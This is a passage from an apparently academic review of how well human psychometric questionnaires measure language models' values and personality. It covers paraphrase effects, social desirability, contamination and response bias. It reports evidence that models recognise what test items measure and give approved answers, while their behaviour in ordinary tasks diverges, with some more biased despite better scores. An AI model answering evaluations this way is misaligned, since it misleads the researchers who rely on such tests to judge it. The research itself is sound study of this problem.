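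Some of the agreement between inventories may also reflect a general tendency in all the answers. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, scores for the same trait correlated at 0.84. This was only 0.28 above the average for different traits, so their average absolute correlation was about 0.56. The gap was larger in Flan-PaLM 540B, at 0.51.

A further experiment added adjectives to the prompt that described a trait at nine levels of strength. In 11 of the 12 models tested, the requested level and the resulting score correlated at 0.80 or more on average. The questionnaire evidently detects a change in the role a model plays. But if a short description can change the score that much, the score describes the model in that role, and we need other evidence to show that the model has one underlying profile.

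### Synonyms and paraphrases

Rewording the items is the more direct test. Two studies from 2024, led by Akshat Gupta and Bangzhao Shu, had already found that models' answers to personality items changed when the researchers reversed the answer options, negated the items or altered details that carried no meaning. The models they tested are now old, but Jung and colleagues took two tests from these studies and added a third, in which they reworded the items.

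They used the first MFQ, a 22-item sexism scale and an eight-item racism scale. Each item had its own prompt, and each model answered five times. The new wordings range from a single synonym to a different sentence, as these examples from the MFQ show.

| Original item | Reworded item | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Whether or not someone was cruel | Whether or not someone was brutal | One synonym |
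| Whether or not someone acted unfairly | Whether or not someone behaved unjustly | Two synonyms |
| Justice is the most important requirement for a society. | For a good society, justice is essential. | Weaker claim |
| It can never be right to kill a human being. | Taking a human life is always morally wrong. | New evaluative term |

Only the first pair is a minimal pair. A respondent could agree that justice is essential but deny that it matters most, and "morally wrong" brings in a judgement that the original expresses with "right". Jung and colleagues report one consistency figure per scale, so their results don't show whether "brutal" changed fewer answers than the freer rewrites did.

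Besides rewording the items, they reversed the order of the answer options and, separately, replaced the colon at the end of the prompt with a question mark. The next table averages their figures over the 17 models. Each entry is the share of answers that stayed the same, followed by the range from the least to the most consistent model.

| Change | Sexism scale | MFQ | Racism scale |
|---|---|---|---|
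| Reworded items | 0.57 (0.41–0.74) | 0.63 (0.41–0.85) | 0.62 (0.33–0.88) |
| Reversed answer options | 0.65 (0.19–0.91) | 0.58 (0.40–0.72) | 0.62 (0.00–0.90) |
| Colon to question mark | 0.92 (0.80–1.00) | 0.88 (0.61–0.97) | 0.89 (0.64–1.00) |

Jung and colleagues judged the models' reliability acceptable after rewording and low after the answer options were reversed, but they used a different standard for each. For rewording, they compared the models' consistency with people's. For reversal, they expected a consistency close to 1, because reversing the options does not change the meaning and hardly affects people. Reversal had the larger effect relative to these expectations, but the two changes altered about the same number of answers on average. Individual models differed a lot. Llama 3.1 8B kept 74 percent of its answers on the sexism scale after rewording and 27 percent after reversal,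 while Qwen 2.5 14B kept 68 percent and 91 percent.

The punctuation test gives a rough measure of background noise. On the MFQ, models changed about 12 percent of their answers when only a punctuation mark changed and 37 percent when the items were reworded, so for most models rewording had an effect beyond ordinary variation. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is an exception that fits the noise view. It changed 33 percent of its MFQ answers after the punctuation change and 38 percent after rewording, which suggests that the wording of the items caused little of its inconsistency.

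The figures only partly support the claim that capable models answer paraphrases alike. On the racism scale, Llama 3.3 70B kept 88 percent of its answers and Llama 3.1 8B only 49 percent. On the MFQ, size made little difference, and Qwen 2.5 72B (56 percent) was less consistent than Qwen 2.5 7B (65 percent). One possible reason for the difference between the scales is that the larger models have learned to reject racist statements outright, and an answer at the end of the scale is easy to repeat whatever the wording.

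These changes average out only if increases and decreases roughly balance. Suppose that rewording changes 37 percent of the answers by one point each. If each change is equally likely to go up or down, as the noise view requires, the mean of a foundation's six items will typically move by about 0.25 points, and an average over ten such rewordings will be off by only about 0.08. If all the changes go up, the mean rises by 0.37 points, and averaging over more rewordings of that kind does not reduce the shift.

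### Value profiles across prompts and languages

Jung and colleagues counted changes in single answers. A value profile could stay the same despite many such changes, because it depends on the relative size of averages. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined these profiles in *Knowing But Not Doing*. They gave the 40-item PVQ to ten models from American and Chinese companies, using five versions of the prompt and running each one ten times with the items in random order.

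Across the five versions, the standard deviation of a value score averaged 9.3 percent of its mean, or about 0.37 points on the six-point scale for a value with a mean of 4. Averaging over all five versions, as the researchers did, would reduce the error to about 0.17 points if the five resemble a random sample of the prompts other researchers might write.

However, they left the 40 items unchanged and reworded the instructions and the scale labels. One version asked how much each description was "like me", another asked how well it was "aligned with my approach", and a third named the questionnaire and the psychologist who designed it. The result therefore shows moderate sensitivity to how a researcher asks for a self-report. Replacing a word in an item with a synonym might have a smaller or larger effect.

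The models also answered a validated Chinese translation. For each model, Huang, Qin and colleagues correlated the ten value scores in English with the ten in Chinese. The correlations ranged from 0.954, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6, to 0.991, for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet and for Kimi K2. This agreement is more impressive because translation changes far more than rewording does. If the order of the values depended on particular English words, it should have changed in Chinese.

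A correlation would miss a uniform rise in the scores, though. The same study also compared different models. Excluding Gemini, the one outlier, every pair correlated above 0.85 on the PVQ, and the average model profile correlated at 0.91 with the average profile of 47 human participants. One model's profiles in two languages correlated more strongly than two models' profiles usually did, but not by much. Much of what stayed stable was an order of values that nearly all the models share, with universalism and benevolence near the top and power near the bottom. A model could reproduce that order because it has learned from text which values people approve of.

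*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (Shao, Tao and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence of differences between models. The researchers gave nine models seven questionnaires, including the first MFQ, five times each in Chinese and English. Repeated runs of the same model differed much less than runs of different models, and the researchers could identify the model from a set of its answers. Language still changed the shape of the profiles. Scores for purity, loyalty and authority tended to be higher in Chinese, and those for fairness lower.

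This study also shows that a result can be stable and distinctive without measuring what it was meant to measure. The researchers could not get a valid answer in 13 percent of cases, even after retrying. The share was 27 percent for loyalty and 22 percent for purity, and across models it ranged from 2 percent for one small Gemini model to 38 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2. The pattern of missing answers helped to identify the models, but how often a model fails to answer questions about loyalty doesn't measure how much it values loyalty. Shao and colleagues accordingly call the profiles behavioural signatures and attribute no human-like traits to the models.

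### Changes of viewpoint and procedure

Researchers can also separate noise from systematic effects by rewording longer texts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) used 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. A language model rewrote each one in 11 ways, and four other models then judged who was at fault. Because the study used moral dilemmas rather than questionnaire items, applying its results to questionnaires is an inference.

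Small surface edits, which removed a sentence, changed an irrelevant detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts. When the researchers asked the same question again, the verdicts changed in 4 to 13 percent of cases, so surface edits had little effect beyond ordinary noise. Changes of viewpoint, which retold the story either in the first person without the forum's vocabulary or in the third person with the narrator as "the main person", altered 24.3 percent. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas and found the central conflict intact in all of them.

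The stability under surface edits supports the noise view less than it seems to, because those edits left almost every sentence unchanged and did not test synonyms. The viewpoint versions reworded the whole story, so part of their effect may have come from new vocabulary. A defender of the noise view can also reply that changing the viewpoint changes more than the wording. Someone who asks "Am I at fault?" may want comfort as well as a verdict, while an outsider describing the same events is not asking for comfort.

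That reply doesn't cover the effects of procedure. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva used 1,200 of the original and rewritten dilemmas to compare three ways of asking: explanation before verdict, instructions in a separate system message, and no instructions at all. The two structured versions produced the same verdict in 67.6 percent of cases, and all three matched in only 35.7 percent. The 35.7 percent figure probably overstates the problem, because without instructions the models gave free-form advice that another model had to sort into five categories, and two people who sorted a sample of these replies agreed on only 66.1 percent. But comparing the two structured versions required no such sorting, and about a third of the verdicts still differed because of a change in procedure that had nothing to do with the dilemma.

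Viewpoint may matter for the PVQ because its items describe another person. Changing "It is important to him to have a good time" to "It is important to me to have a good time" would alter only the viewpoint. If models respond to value items as they do to the dilemmas, this change could matter more than replacing "good time" with a synonym.

### People and models compared

In *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits* (2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues compared people and models on original and reworded versions of personality scales. The models' answers were highly sensitive to changes in wording, more so than people's. The models' scores also varied more than people's across repeats of the same test. The researchers concluded that a model's personality depends on the input and is not a fixed trait.

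This seems to contradict Jung and colleagues, who found most models within the human range. But their cut-off is lenient, so a model can pass while being less consistent than the average person. The scales also differ, and people may hold firmer views of their own sociability than of whether justice is the most important requirement for a society, which would make their answers more consistent on a personality test than on the MFQ.

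The comparison by Wang and colleagues casts doubt on model scores from a single version of a test, but less on the claim that the average over many versions is meaningful. Since the models varied even on identical items, some of their inconsistency across versions was random variation between runs, which averaging removes. To isolate the effect of wording, one would have to subtract that variation from the differences between versions.

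### From a stable answer to a measurement

If averaging over any large set of paraphrases gives the same profile for a model, that profile is a reliable estimate of *T* + *B*. But we can't tell from its stability how much of it is *B*, just as we can't tell from repeatable weights whether a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high.

A result from Jung and colleagues shows how repeatable such an artefact can be. Google's small Gemma 3 1B gave the same answers on the racism scale when the punctuation changed, but every answer changed when the answer options were reversed. If the answers had reflected an opinion about the statements, they would have stayed the same after the reversal. Larger models were much more consistent, but few had a consistency near 1.

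Psychologists usually check scores against something outside the questionnaire. Jung and colleagues first checked the scales against one another. Across models, racism scores correlated with sexism scores (0.47), and support for authority correlated with benevolent sexism, the idea that women need men's protection (0.43). Concern for fairness fell as hostile sexism rose (−0.37). All three correlations match findings in people, so on this evidence alone the scores look like measurements of the models.

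The researchers then compared the scores with what the models did in ordinary tasks:

- For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for men and women of the same ages and occupations, and the researchers counted stereotyped words, such as "warm" for women and "leader" for men.
- For racism, each model recommended neighbourhoods in ten American cities to people who differed only in being Black or white. The researchers compared the economic standing of the recommended areas.
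- For morality, each model gave advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice favoured the relevant moral foundation. Its judgements matched those of two human annotators in 88 percent of a sample.

If the questionnaire scores described the models, models with higher scores should have shown more of the corresponding behaviour. The correlation between scores and behaviour was negative or only weakly positive for every construct. It was negative for sexism and racism, so models that scored as less prejudiced tended to behave in more prejudiced ways. Within model families, larger models tended to score lower on the racism scale but showed more bias in their housing advice. The areas recommended to white and Black users differed by 0.86 points on the researchers' index for Qwen 2.5 7B and by 3.21 points for Qwen 2.5 72B.

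The evidence is weaker for the moral foundations than for racism. The models' advice differed little, with authority scores between 0.23 and 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes a correlation hard to detect. Each construct also had only one task, and a model that writes stereotyped letters might still treat men and women equally in other work. These objections could explain a correlation near zero, but they don't readily explain a negative one.

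Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" sets off responses that a model has learned in safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. Safety training would then contribute to *B*, as defined above. Every recognisable paraphrase of the statement would set off the same trained response, so the score would be stable under rewording. It would also be a poor guide to behaviour in tasks that do not set off that response, such as writing the reference letter.

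The external check gave a milder result for values. Huang, Qin and colleagues built 3,000 scenarios from requests for advice on Reddit and had models and people choose between actions that expressed different values. The models' choices varied by only 2.5 percent with the prompt, compared with 9.3 percent for the PVQ. But the value profile from their choices correlated at only 0.32 with the profile from the questionnaire, compared with 0.41 for people. A weak link to behaviour therefore can't by itself show that a model's score is meaningless, unless the same argument applies to people. People's scores are also supported by a large body of other evidence, which researchers would have to build from scratch for models.

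Serapio-García accepts prediction as a fair test. In the St John's College news item, he described the framework as a way to find out how well an evaluation can "predict behaviour in the real world". His team found that models given a personality role wrote social media posts that matched it. Jung and colleagues tested models without a role, which is how most researchers report a model's values, and found that the scores did not predict behaviour.

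### What would refute the view

A decisive experiment would compare the average profiles from two large sets of paraphrases of the same value items, written by different people and checked for equivalence by human raters. If wording only adds noise, the two profiles should agree within sampling error. If they still differ by more than that with 50 paraphrases of each item, the model has no single profile for the averages to recover. The comparison has to be made separately for each model and value because, as with the paraphrased political questionnaires, a high correlation across all items can hide a large change in one model's result.

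The direction of the changes matters as much as their size. If paraphrases containing a certain kind of word, such as an evaluative term, raise answers across many items and models, the effect is systematic rather than noise. The average would depend on how many such paraphrases the set includes.

Even a perfectly stable average might not describe the model, because averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove an influence they all share. Reversing the answer options, or rewriting items so that the construct is harder to recognise, can reveal such an influence. If the averaged profile changed substantially under these tests, or failed to predict behaviour across a range of relevant tasks, the claim that it shows the model's values would be false, though the score would still describe how the model answers this kind of questionnaire.

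## The view that models recognise what an item measures

According to the second view of wording effects, a score can stay the same across paraphrases because the model recognises what every version measures. For example, "It is important to them to be rich" is clearly about money and status. A model that has learned how people regard greed may answer that the description does not fit it, and do the same for the other two power items on the PVQ. The three low answers then look like a stable indifference to power.

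On this view, an item's wording reveals the construct it measures, and the model gives the answer it has learned people approve of to every item on that construct. Its scores could therefore be coherent even if it had no underlying disposition that would also appear in its other work.

A model could take the first step without the others, just as a person can see that a question is about greed and still answer it frankly. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently in models. That evidence concerns tests in general, but it is a reason to check each step separately for questionnaires.

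On this view, replacing a word with a synonym should barely change a model's answer if the construct stays obvious, while wording that disguises the construct should change the answer more, even if people find the two versions equivalent.

### Approved answers in people and in models

Psychologists call the tendency to give answers that others would approve of social desirability. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Edwards's 1953 work on the link between how desirable a trait seems and how often people claim it. Later scales detect the tendency with flattering statements that are true of few people, such as always being willing to admit a mistake.

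Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, tested whether models give socially desirable answers to a 100-item personality questionnaire. They kept the items the same and varied how many appeared in each prompt. When each prompt contained 20 items instead of one, GPT-4's neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02 on a five-point scale and its agreeableness score rose from 3.64 to 4.41. Across five traits, the average shift towards the desirable end was 1.20 standard deviations of human scores.

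Two further results suggest that GPT-4 was reacting to the test itself. It identified five random items as part of a personality survey more than 90 percent of the time. And when the prompt described the items as a personality survey, a single item produced about the same shift as five items together. The single-item shift can't come from the model keeping its answers consistent with one another, which might also happen when a model answers 20 items at once.

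The shift persisted when the items were paraphrased, as the recognition view predicts. Reversing all the items roughly halved it, so response bias may account for part of the shift. The models tested are now several generations old.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026) ran the closest test on more recent models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*. They gave nine models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 families 50 invented personas and told them to answer a personality questionnaire either honestly or in a way that made the best possible impression. With ordinary rating scales, the instruction to impress moved scores on all five traits towards the desirable end in all nine models, and all 45 shifts were statistically significant.

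The researchers then arranged the same 60 statements in 30 pairs. The two statements in a pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the model had to say which was more accurate. Only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant. The scores from the pairs still reflected the assigned personas reasonably well, though usually less well than the ratings did.

The models in this experiment were told to make a good impression, so it is not a replication of Salecha and colleagues' experiment. It shows that recent models can identify the approved answers and give them throughout a whole questionnaire. People can also fake a test in this way, but that doesn't show that they normally do.

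Both experiments used personality items. For values, Ye and colleagues cite work in which models avoided claiming less desirable values such as hedonism when asked directly but expressed them when prompted indirectly.

### Recognition and training-data contamination

The questionnaires may also have been in the models' training data. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2025) measured this contamination in 21 models, using four questionnaires: the 40-item PVQ (PVQ-40), the MFQ, the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI-44) for personality, and a test of "dark" traits such as narcissism.

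| Task for the model | Average result | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write out an item, given the questionnaire's name and the item's number | Similarity to the real item 0.31 | 0.32 for a plain definition of the construct |
| Fill in an item's missing keyword | 39% correct | 79% for GPT-5 |
| Choose the construct an item measures from a list | F1 0.94 | About 0.20 for guessing among five traits |
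| State the score for each answer option | Average error 0.44 points | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Choose the answer that yields a requested score | Average error 0.45 points | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

F1 combines the share of relevant items that a model finds with the share of its choices that are correct, with 1 as a perfect score. Han and colleagues read the results as strong evidence of contamination, but the results in the first and third rows conflict. The average model could name almost every construct, yet its attempts to recall an item were no closer to the real item than a definition would be. Naming the construct doesn't require having seen the questionnaire, since a person who had never heard of the PVQ could match a sentence about being rich to "power" on a list of ten values.

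GPT-5 shows clearer signs of memory, with a similarity of 0.56 and an average scoring error of only 0.01 points. Its recall of keywords also suggests memory, though a word missing from the first sentence of a PVQ-40 item can often be guessed from the second.

Researchers who paraphrase a questionnaire because models may have memorised it can prevent verbatim recall, but models can still recognise what the questionnaire measures if the new wording still makes this obvious.

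### Questionnaire scores and ordinary answers

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest test of the recognition view and one of the few on value items. Song and colleagues gave the PVQ-40, the PVQ-21, the BFI-44 and a ten-item version of the BFI to eight open-weight models, two each from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families. They presented the answer options in both orders and averaged the results.

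For comparison, they used a measure that doesn't ask a model to describe itself. It comes from a dataset that Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) built in *Value Portrait* from 104 real questions and requests for advice, each with five answers written by GPT-4o. 681 people rated how similar answers were to their own thoughts and completed the PVQ-21. An answer counts as expressing benevolence, for example, if people with higher benevolence scores tended to rate it as closer to their own thinking, with a correlation of at least 0.30.

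Song and colleagues calculated the probability that each model would reply with each of these answers. They scored each value by averaging the log-probabilities of the answers that express it. This gives a second value profile for every model, based on what the model is likely to write.

The PVQ-40 and PVQ-21 gave similar rankings of the ten values, with an average rank correlation of 0.74. The response probabilities correlated at only 0.31 with the PVQ-40 and 0.28 with the PVQ-21. The two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other, but at only 0.26 and 0.11 with the probabilities. Individual models differed widely from these averages. On the PVQ-40, the correlation with the probabilities was 0.72 for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.08 for Qwen 3 30B.

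Some gap between self-description and choice is normal, as Huang, Qin and colleagues found in people. But if approved answers inflate a model's questionnaire scores, disapproved values should rank higher in the response probabilities than in the questionnaire. Power did so in all eight models. Hedonism ranked lower in all eight, which contradicts both that expectation and the work that Ye and colleagues cite.

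The answers to individual items were also organised differently. Song and colleagues used eta-squared, the share of variation in one model's item scores that the construct explains:

η² = variation between the construct means / total variation of the item scores

If a model gave all the benevolence items a 6 and all the power items a 1, and was just as uniform within every other value, η² would be 1. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, η² can be calculated for a single respondent. Grouping the items at random would give an η² of about 0.231 for the 40 value items and 0.093 for the 44 personality items. The models' average η² was 0.526 and 0.492 respectively, so they tended to answer items on the same construct alike. When η² was calculated from the response probabilities, it was no higher than chance.

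To test recognition, the researchers showed each model an item and the definition of a construct and asked whether the item measured that construct. Seven models gave usable answers. Mean F1 was 0.69 for the PVQ-40, 0.72 for the PVQ-21, 0.83 for the BFI-44 and 0.80 for its short version. Always answering yes would score about 0.18 on the PVQ-40. For the question-and-answer pairs, F1 was only 0.09.

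Models recognise what the questionnaires measure, and they answer coherently. It is less clear whether the recognition explains the coherence, because the models that recognised constructs best were not the most coherent. On the BFI-44, GPT-OSS-120B had the highest recognition score of the seven models (0.98) and the lowest η² (0.146), while Gemma 3 4B had the lowest recognition score (0.67) and the highest η² (0.787). Across the seven, recognition score and η² correlate at about −0.7 for personality and close to zero for values. Seven models are too few for firm conclusions, and they differ in many other respects. Still, recognition is evidently not enough to make a model answer coherently. An experiment that changes recognition within the same model is much more informative.

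### Rewriting 84 items

Song and colleagues ran that experiment by rewriting all 40 PVQ items and all 44 BFI items. They aimed to keep each item's construct, response options and scoring direction while replacing words that name the attribute with descriptions of behaviour. For example, "Is talkative" became someone who "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". The item on being rich now described a person whose bank balance keeps growing and who wants a house, car and watch that most people could never afford.

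The researchers used two tests to check whether the constructs had become less obvious. They first matched each item to the construct definition with the closest embedding. The share of correct matches fell from 0.775 to 0.425 for values and from 0.773 to 0.477 for personality. They then repeated the yes-or-no recognition test with all eight models. Mean F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for personality but only from 0.70 to 0.63 for values.

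The models then answered the rewritten questionnaires. The table shows η² for each.

| Model | Values, original | Values, rewritten | Personality, original | Personality, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.715 | 0.520 | 0.733 | 0.306 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.598 | 0.325 | 0.513 | 0.315 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.580 | 0.607 | 0.323 | 0.290 |
| Qwen 3 30B | 0.339 | 0.506 | 0.619 | 0.115 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.669 | 0.426 | 0.519 | 0.134 |
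| Gemma 3 4B | 0.601 | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.532 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.510 | 0.322 | 0.146 | 0.108 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.200 | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.128 |
| Mean | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.492 | 0.241 |

On the personality items, η² fell in all eight models and its mean roughly halved. On the value items, it fell in five models and rose in three. The significance test gives the probability of a mean drop at least this large if each model's change were equally likely to be up or down. Eight models allow 2⁸ = 256 combinations of signs. For the personality items, only the observed combination gives a drop this large, so p = 1/256, or 0.004. For the value items, 20 combinations give a drop at least as large as the observed one, so p = 20/256, or 0.078.

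The contrast is sharper after subtracting chance levels. The personality items fell from 0.399 above chance to 0.148, a loss of 63 percent, while the value items fell from 0.295 to 0.201, a loss of 32 percent.

The value result is weaker evidence, mainly because the rewriting hid the values poorly. An item on religious belief, which counts towards tradition in the PVQ, became one about a person who attends services every week, keeps the fasts and prays before big decisions. An item on caring for nature became one about recycling, cycling and giving money to replant forests. The embedding check did not detect this problem because it responds to changes in vocabulary, but a language model can still recognise what praying and fasting have in common. The theory is about what models recognise, so the small drop in F1 is the more relevant check.

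The small effect on values may therefore reflect a small reduction in recognition. For every 0.01 that F1 fell, η² fell by about 0.015 on the personality items and 0.013 on the value items. These ratios are roughly what one would expect if recognition mattered equally in both questionnaires and the value experiment had changed it less, though two questionnaires can't establish such a relationship. Two of the three models whose η² rose, Qwen 3 30B and GPT-OSS-20B, had shown no clear grouping by value on the original items, so there was little for the rewriting to remove. The view doesn't explain why Qwen 3 30B then became much more coherent.

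The value profiles changed only moderately. A model's rankings of the ten values on the original and rewritten items correlated at 0.72 on average, almost the same as the 0.74 between the PVQ-40 and the PVQ-21. By this measure, disguising the items changed the profile about as much as switching to another official version would, which roughly fits the noise view.

Rewriting brought the profiles closer to the response probabilities, from 0.31 to 0.42 for values and from 0.26 to 0.46 for personality. This fits the recognition view, although most of the gap remained. This result and the fall in η² support the claim that recognisable words make answers coherent. Neither shows that the answers became less socially desirable, so the claim that models use those words to choose approved answers needs other evidence.

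### Before and after instruction tuning

Some of that evidence comes from instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into a helpful assistant and teaches it what people approve of. If models' answers are coherent because they match what people approve of, instruction tuning should make the answers more coherent, but only on items whose construct is easy to recognise.

Song and colleagues compared four models with their base versions. Base models don't reliably write a usable answer, so the researchers measured the probabilities of the numbered options instead. The η² values therefore can't be compared with those in the previous table.

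| Items | Base models | Instruction-tuned models | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values, original | 0.417 | 0.613 | +0.196 |
| Values, rewritten | 0.453 | 0.447 | −0.006 |
| Personality, original | 0.379 | 0.361 | −0.018 |
| Personality, rewritten | 0.192 | 0.163 | −0.029 |

As predicted, tuning made answers to the original value items more coherent and left answers to the rewritten ones as they were. The gain was larger on the original items in all four pairs of models, which gives p = 0.0625, the lowest value possible with four pairs. This pattern also suggests another reason why tuned models answered so reliably in Serapio-García and colleagues' study. Tuning may have taught them a consistent set of approved answers.

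The direction of the changes also fits this view. After tuning, scores for benevolence, universalism and agreeableness rose in 11 of 12 comparisons, by 0.88 points on average. The matching scores from response probabilities rose in seven comparisons and fell in five, and their average change was zero.

The personality items do not show the pattern. Rewriting them cut η² by about half in both base and tuned models, so training towards approved answers can't be the main reason for the drop. Base models may also recognise traits, having learned from text which descriptions go together, or the rewritten items may belong together less well. The personality result is statistically stronger, but only the value result depends on instruction tuning as the theory requires.

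In research on social bias, people give fewer socially desirable answers when they judge a described person than when they answer a direct question about a group. Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026), in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, gave four sets of such descriptions to people and to 11 open models. In one set, respondents acted as landlords and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. People rated trans women 0.21 points below men who are not trans. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B also rated trans women lower, by 0.18 points, but the tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher.

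The same models still preferred stereotyped answers in a separate question-answering test when the facts didn't determine the answer. Weeber and colleagues hypothesise, but did not directly test, that explicit words such as "trans" trigger approved answers learned in training. If they are right, an indirect format doesn't help if the text still contains such words.

### Objections to the evidence

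One objection is that the rewriting changed what the items measure. The PVQ item on being independent became a story about someone who "fixed the leaking pipe with a video tutorial" instead of calling a relative. A respondent could identify with that person out of thrift, or reject the description because they have never had a leaking pipe. Concrete behaviour has many causes, so people's answers to such items might be less coherent too. The original items also state general priorities that a language model can at least imitate, while many of the new ones mention kitchens, cars and weekends, which a model doesn't have. The researchers' two checks both used software, so neither shows how people would answer the new versions.

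In base models, η² for the value items rose slightly after rewriting, from 0.417 to 0.453. It should have fallen if the rewritten items were inherently worse, so this result partly answers that objection for values. For the personality items, η² fell sharply in base models, so the objection is stronger for personality.

A second objection is that the standard of comparison, response probabilities over fixed answers, is also an instrument that someone chose, and a noisy instrument will agree poorly with any other. GPT-4o wrote the fixed answers, and a model may assign one a low probability because of its style or length. Song and colleagues used the total log-probability, which penalises long answers, though the gap remained significant when they corrected for length. To check that the fixed answers were plausible, they had each model write ten replies of its own to each question. The most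 probable of the five fixed answers typically ranked fourth among all 15.

The labels are also imperfect. About 46 people rated each answer, and 520 answers with ten values make 5,200 correlations. Even if no answer were truly related to any value, roughly 110 of these correlations would reach 0.30 by chance, compared with the 286 value labels that Song and colleagues used. This noise could help explain why η² was at chance for the response probabilities, and why models rarely recognised the values in the answers.

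Two results show that the instrument measures more than noise. With similarity ratings from people who had not contributed to the labels, grouping the answers by value gave an η² of 0.084, against 0.023 by chance. This structure is weak but real, and the models' probabilities lacked it. Instruction tuning also changed the ten scores from response probabilities in much the same way in all four models (an average similarity of 0.78, where 1 means the same direction). That change was unrelated to the change in the questionnaire scores (−0.10).

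The comparison is also hard to interpret because it changes both the text and the way of answering. In the original *Value Portrait* study, 44 models rated how similar each answer was to their own thoughts. Han and colleagues found benevolence among the highest-ranked values and power among the lowest, much as on a standard questionnaire. So asking a model to rate itself may bring out the approved profile even when the text contains few clues to the value. Separating the two influences would require both ratings and probabilities for both kinds of text.

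The same caution applies to the last part of Song and colleagues' study, in which seven models answered as members of demographic groups, such as people over 80 or people on the political left. The PVQ-40 scores shifted in roughly the same direction as real differences between groups in the European Social Survey, with an average similarity of 0.60, compared with −0.03 for the response probabilities. The models could evidently imitate how such people answer value questionnaires, but this did not carry over to the probabilities they assigned to different pieces of advice.

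### Telling recognition from a real value

A model that recognises what an item measures may still hold the value in question. An honest person also notices that a question is about honesty, and could hardly answer it sensibly otherwise. Holding the value and recognising the approved answer are explanations that predict different responses when items measure the same construct but the approved answer is harder to identify or no longer favours one side.

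To improve on the rewriting experiment, researchers could write several disguised versions of every value item and keep only those that people answer in the same way as the originals but models fail to classify. A model's scores should stay coherent and in the same order if they reflect a disposition. If they depend on recognising what an item measures, they should drift towards chance, and the approved values should no longer score highest.

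Okada and colleagues' method suggests asking respondents to choose between two equally admirable descriptions, such as a person who looks after her friends and one who treats strangers fairly. Since neither description is more desirable, a consistent preference for benevolence or universalism across many such pairs would be evidence of a real priority. Their study used personality statements and took its desirability ratings from two language models, so a version for values would need new ratings, preferably from people.

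The most direct test would be for developers to train copies of one model on ordinary conversations in which the assistant consistently favours, say, caution over novelty, but which avoid the vocabulary of values and questionnaires. If value items measure a disposition, the copies should score higher on security and lower on stimulation than the original model, on both transparent and disguised items. If a copy gave cautious advice but still scored the same as the original model on the transparent items, its answers to those items would depend on what it recognises in the questionnaire.

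## The view that answers follow the response scale

A model can also give consistent answers because it favours one part of the response scale, regardless of the item's content. If it usually answers 4 out of 5, it will score about 4 for care, even when the items are paraphrased or disguised. According to the third view of wording effects, such habits account for much of what researchers report as a model's traits or values.

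Psychologists call such a habit a response bias. The best-known example in people is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of around 10 percent for the effect in human surveys. Models may have other habits too, such as choosing low numbers, the last option in a list, or the option labeled "A".

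### Why reversed items are the classic test

Agreeing with a forward-keyed item indicates more of the construct, and agreeing with a reverse-keyed item indicates less. For neuroticism, "I worry about things" is forward-keyed and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed. Anxious people tend to agree with the first and disagree with the second, while people who agree with everything agree with both. The trait therefore moves the two answers in opposite directions, and a response bias moves them in the same direction.

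A synonym can't separate the two influences, because "I fret about things" is still forward-keyed.

The same logic applies to choices between labelled options. To test whether a model prefers risk, researchers can offer it pairs of lotteries. If option B is always the riskier one, a preference for risk looks the same as a preference for the letter B. Researchers can distinguish the two preferences by making A the riskier option in half of the pairs.

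### Two estimates from two averages

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, express this logic as a formula. Respondent *i* gives item *j* the answer

*x*ᵢⱼ = *m* + *k*ⱼ(θᵢ − *m*) + *b*ᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here *m* is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait level, and ε is noise. The key *k* is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. The response bias *b* is positive for a respondent that tends to give high answers and negative for one that tends to give low answers.

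Averaging over many items makes the noise small. The mean answer to the forward-keyed items, *F*, and the mean answer to the reverse-keyed items, *R*, are then

*F* = θ + *b*

*R* = 2*m* − θ + *b*

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ = *m* + (*F* − *R*)/2

*b* = (*F* + *R*)/2 − *m*

Suppose a model answers on a five-point scale with a midpoint of 3, and its means are 4.2 on the forward-keyed items and 3.4 on the reverse-keyed ones. The trait estimate is 3 + (4.2 − 3.4)/2 = 3.4, and the bias estimate is (4.2 + 3.4)/2 − 3 = 0.8. A questionnaire with only the forward-keyed items would have given a score of 4.2, which looks like a strong trait.

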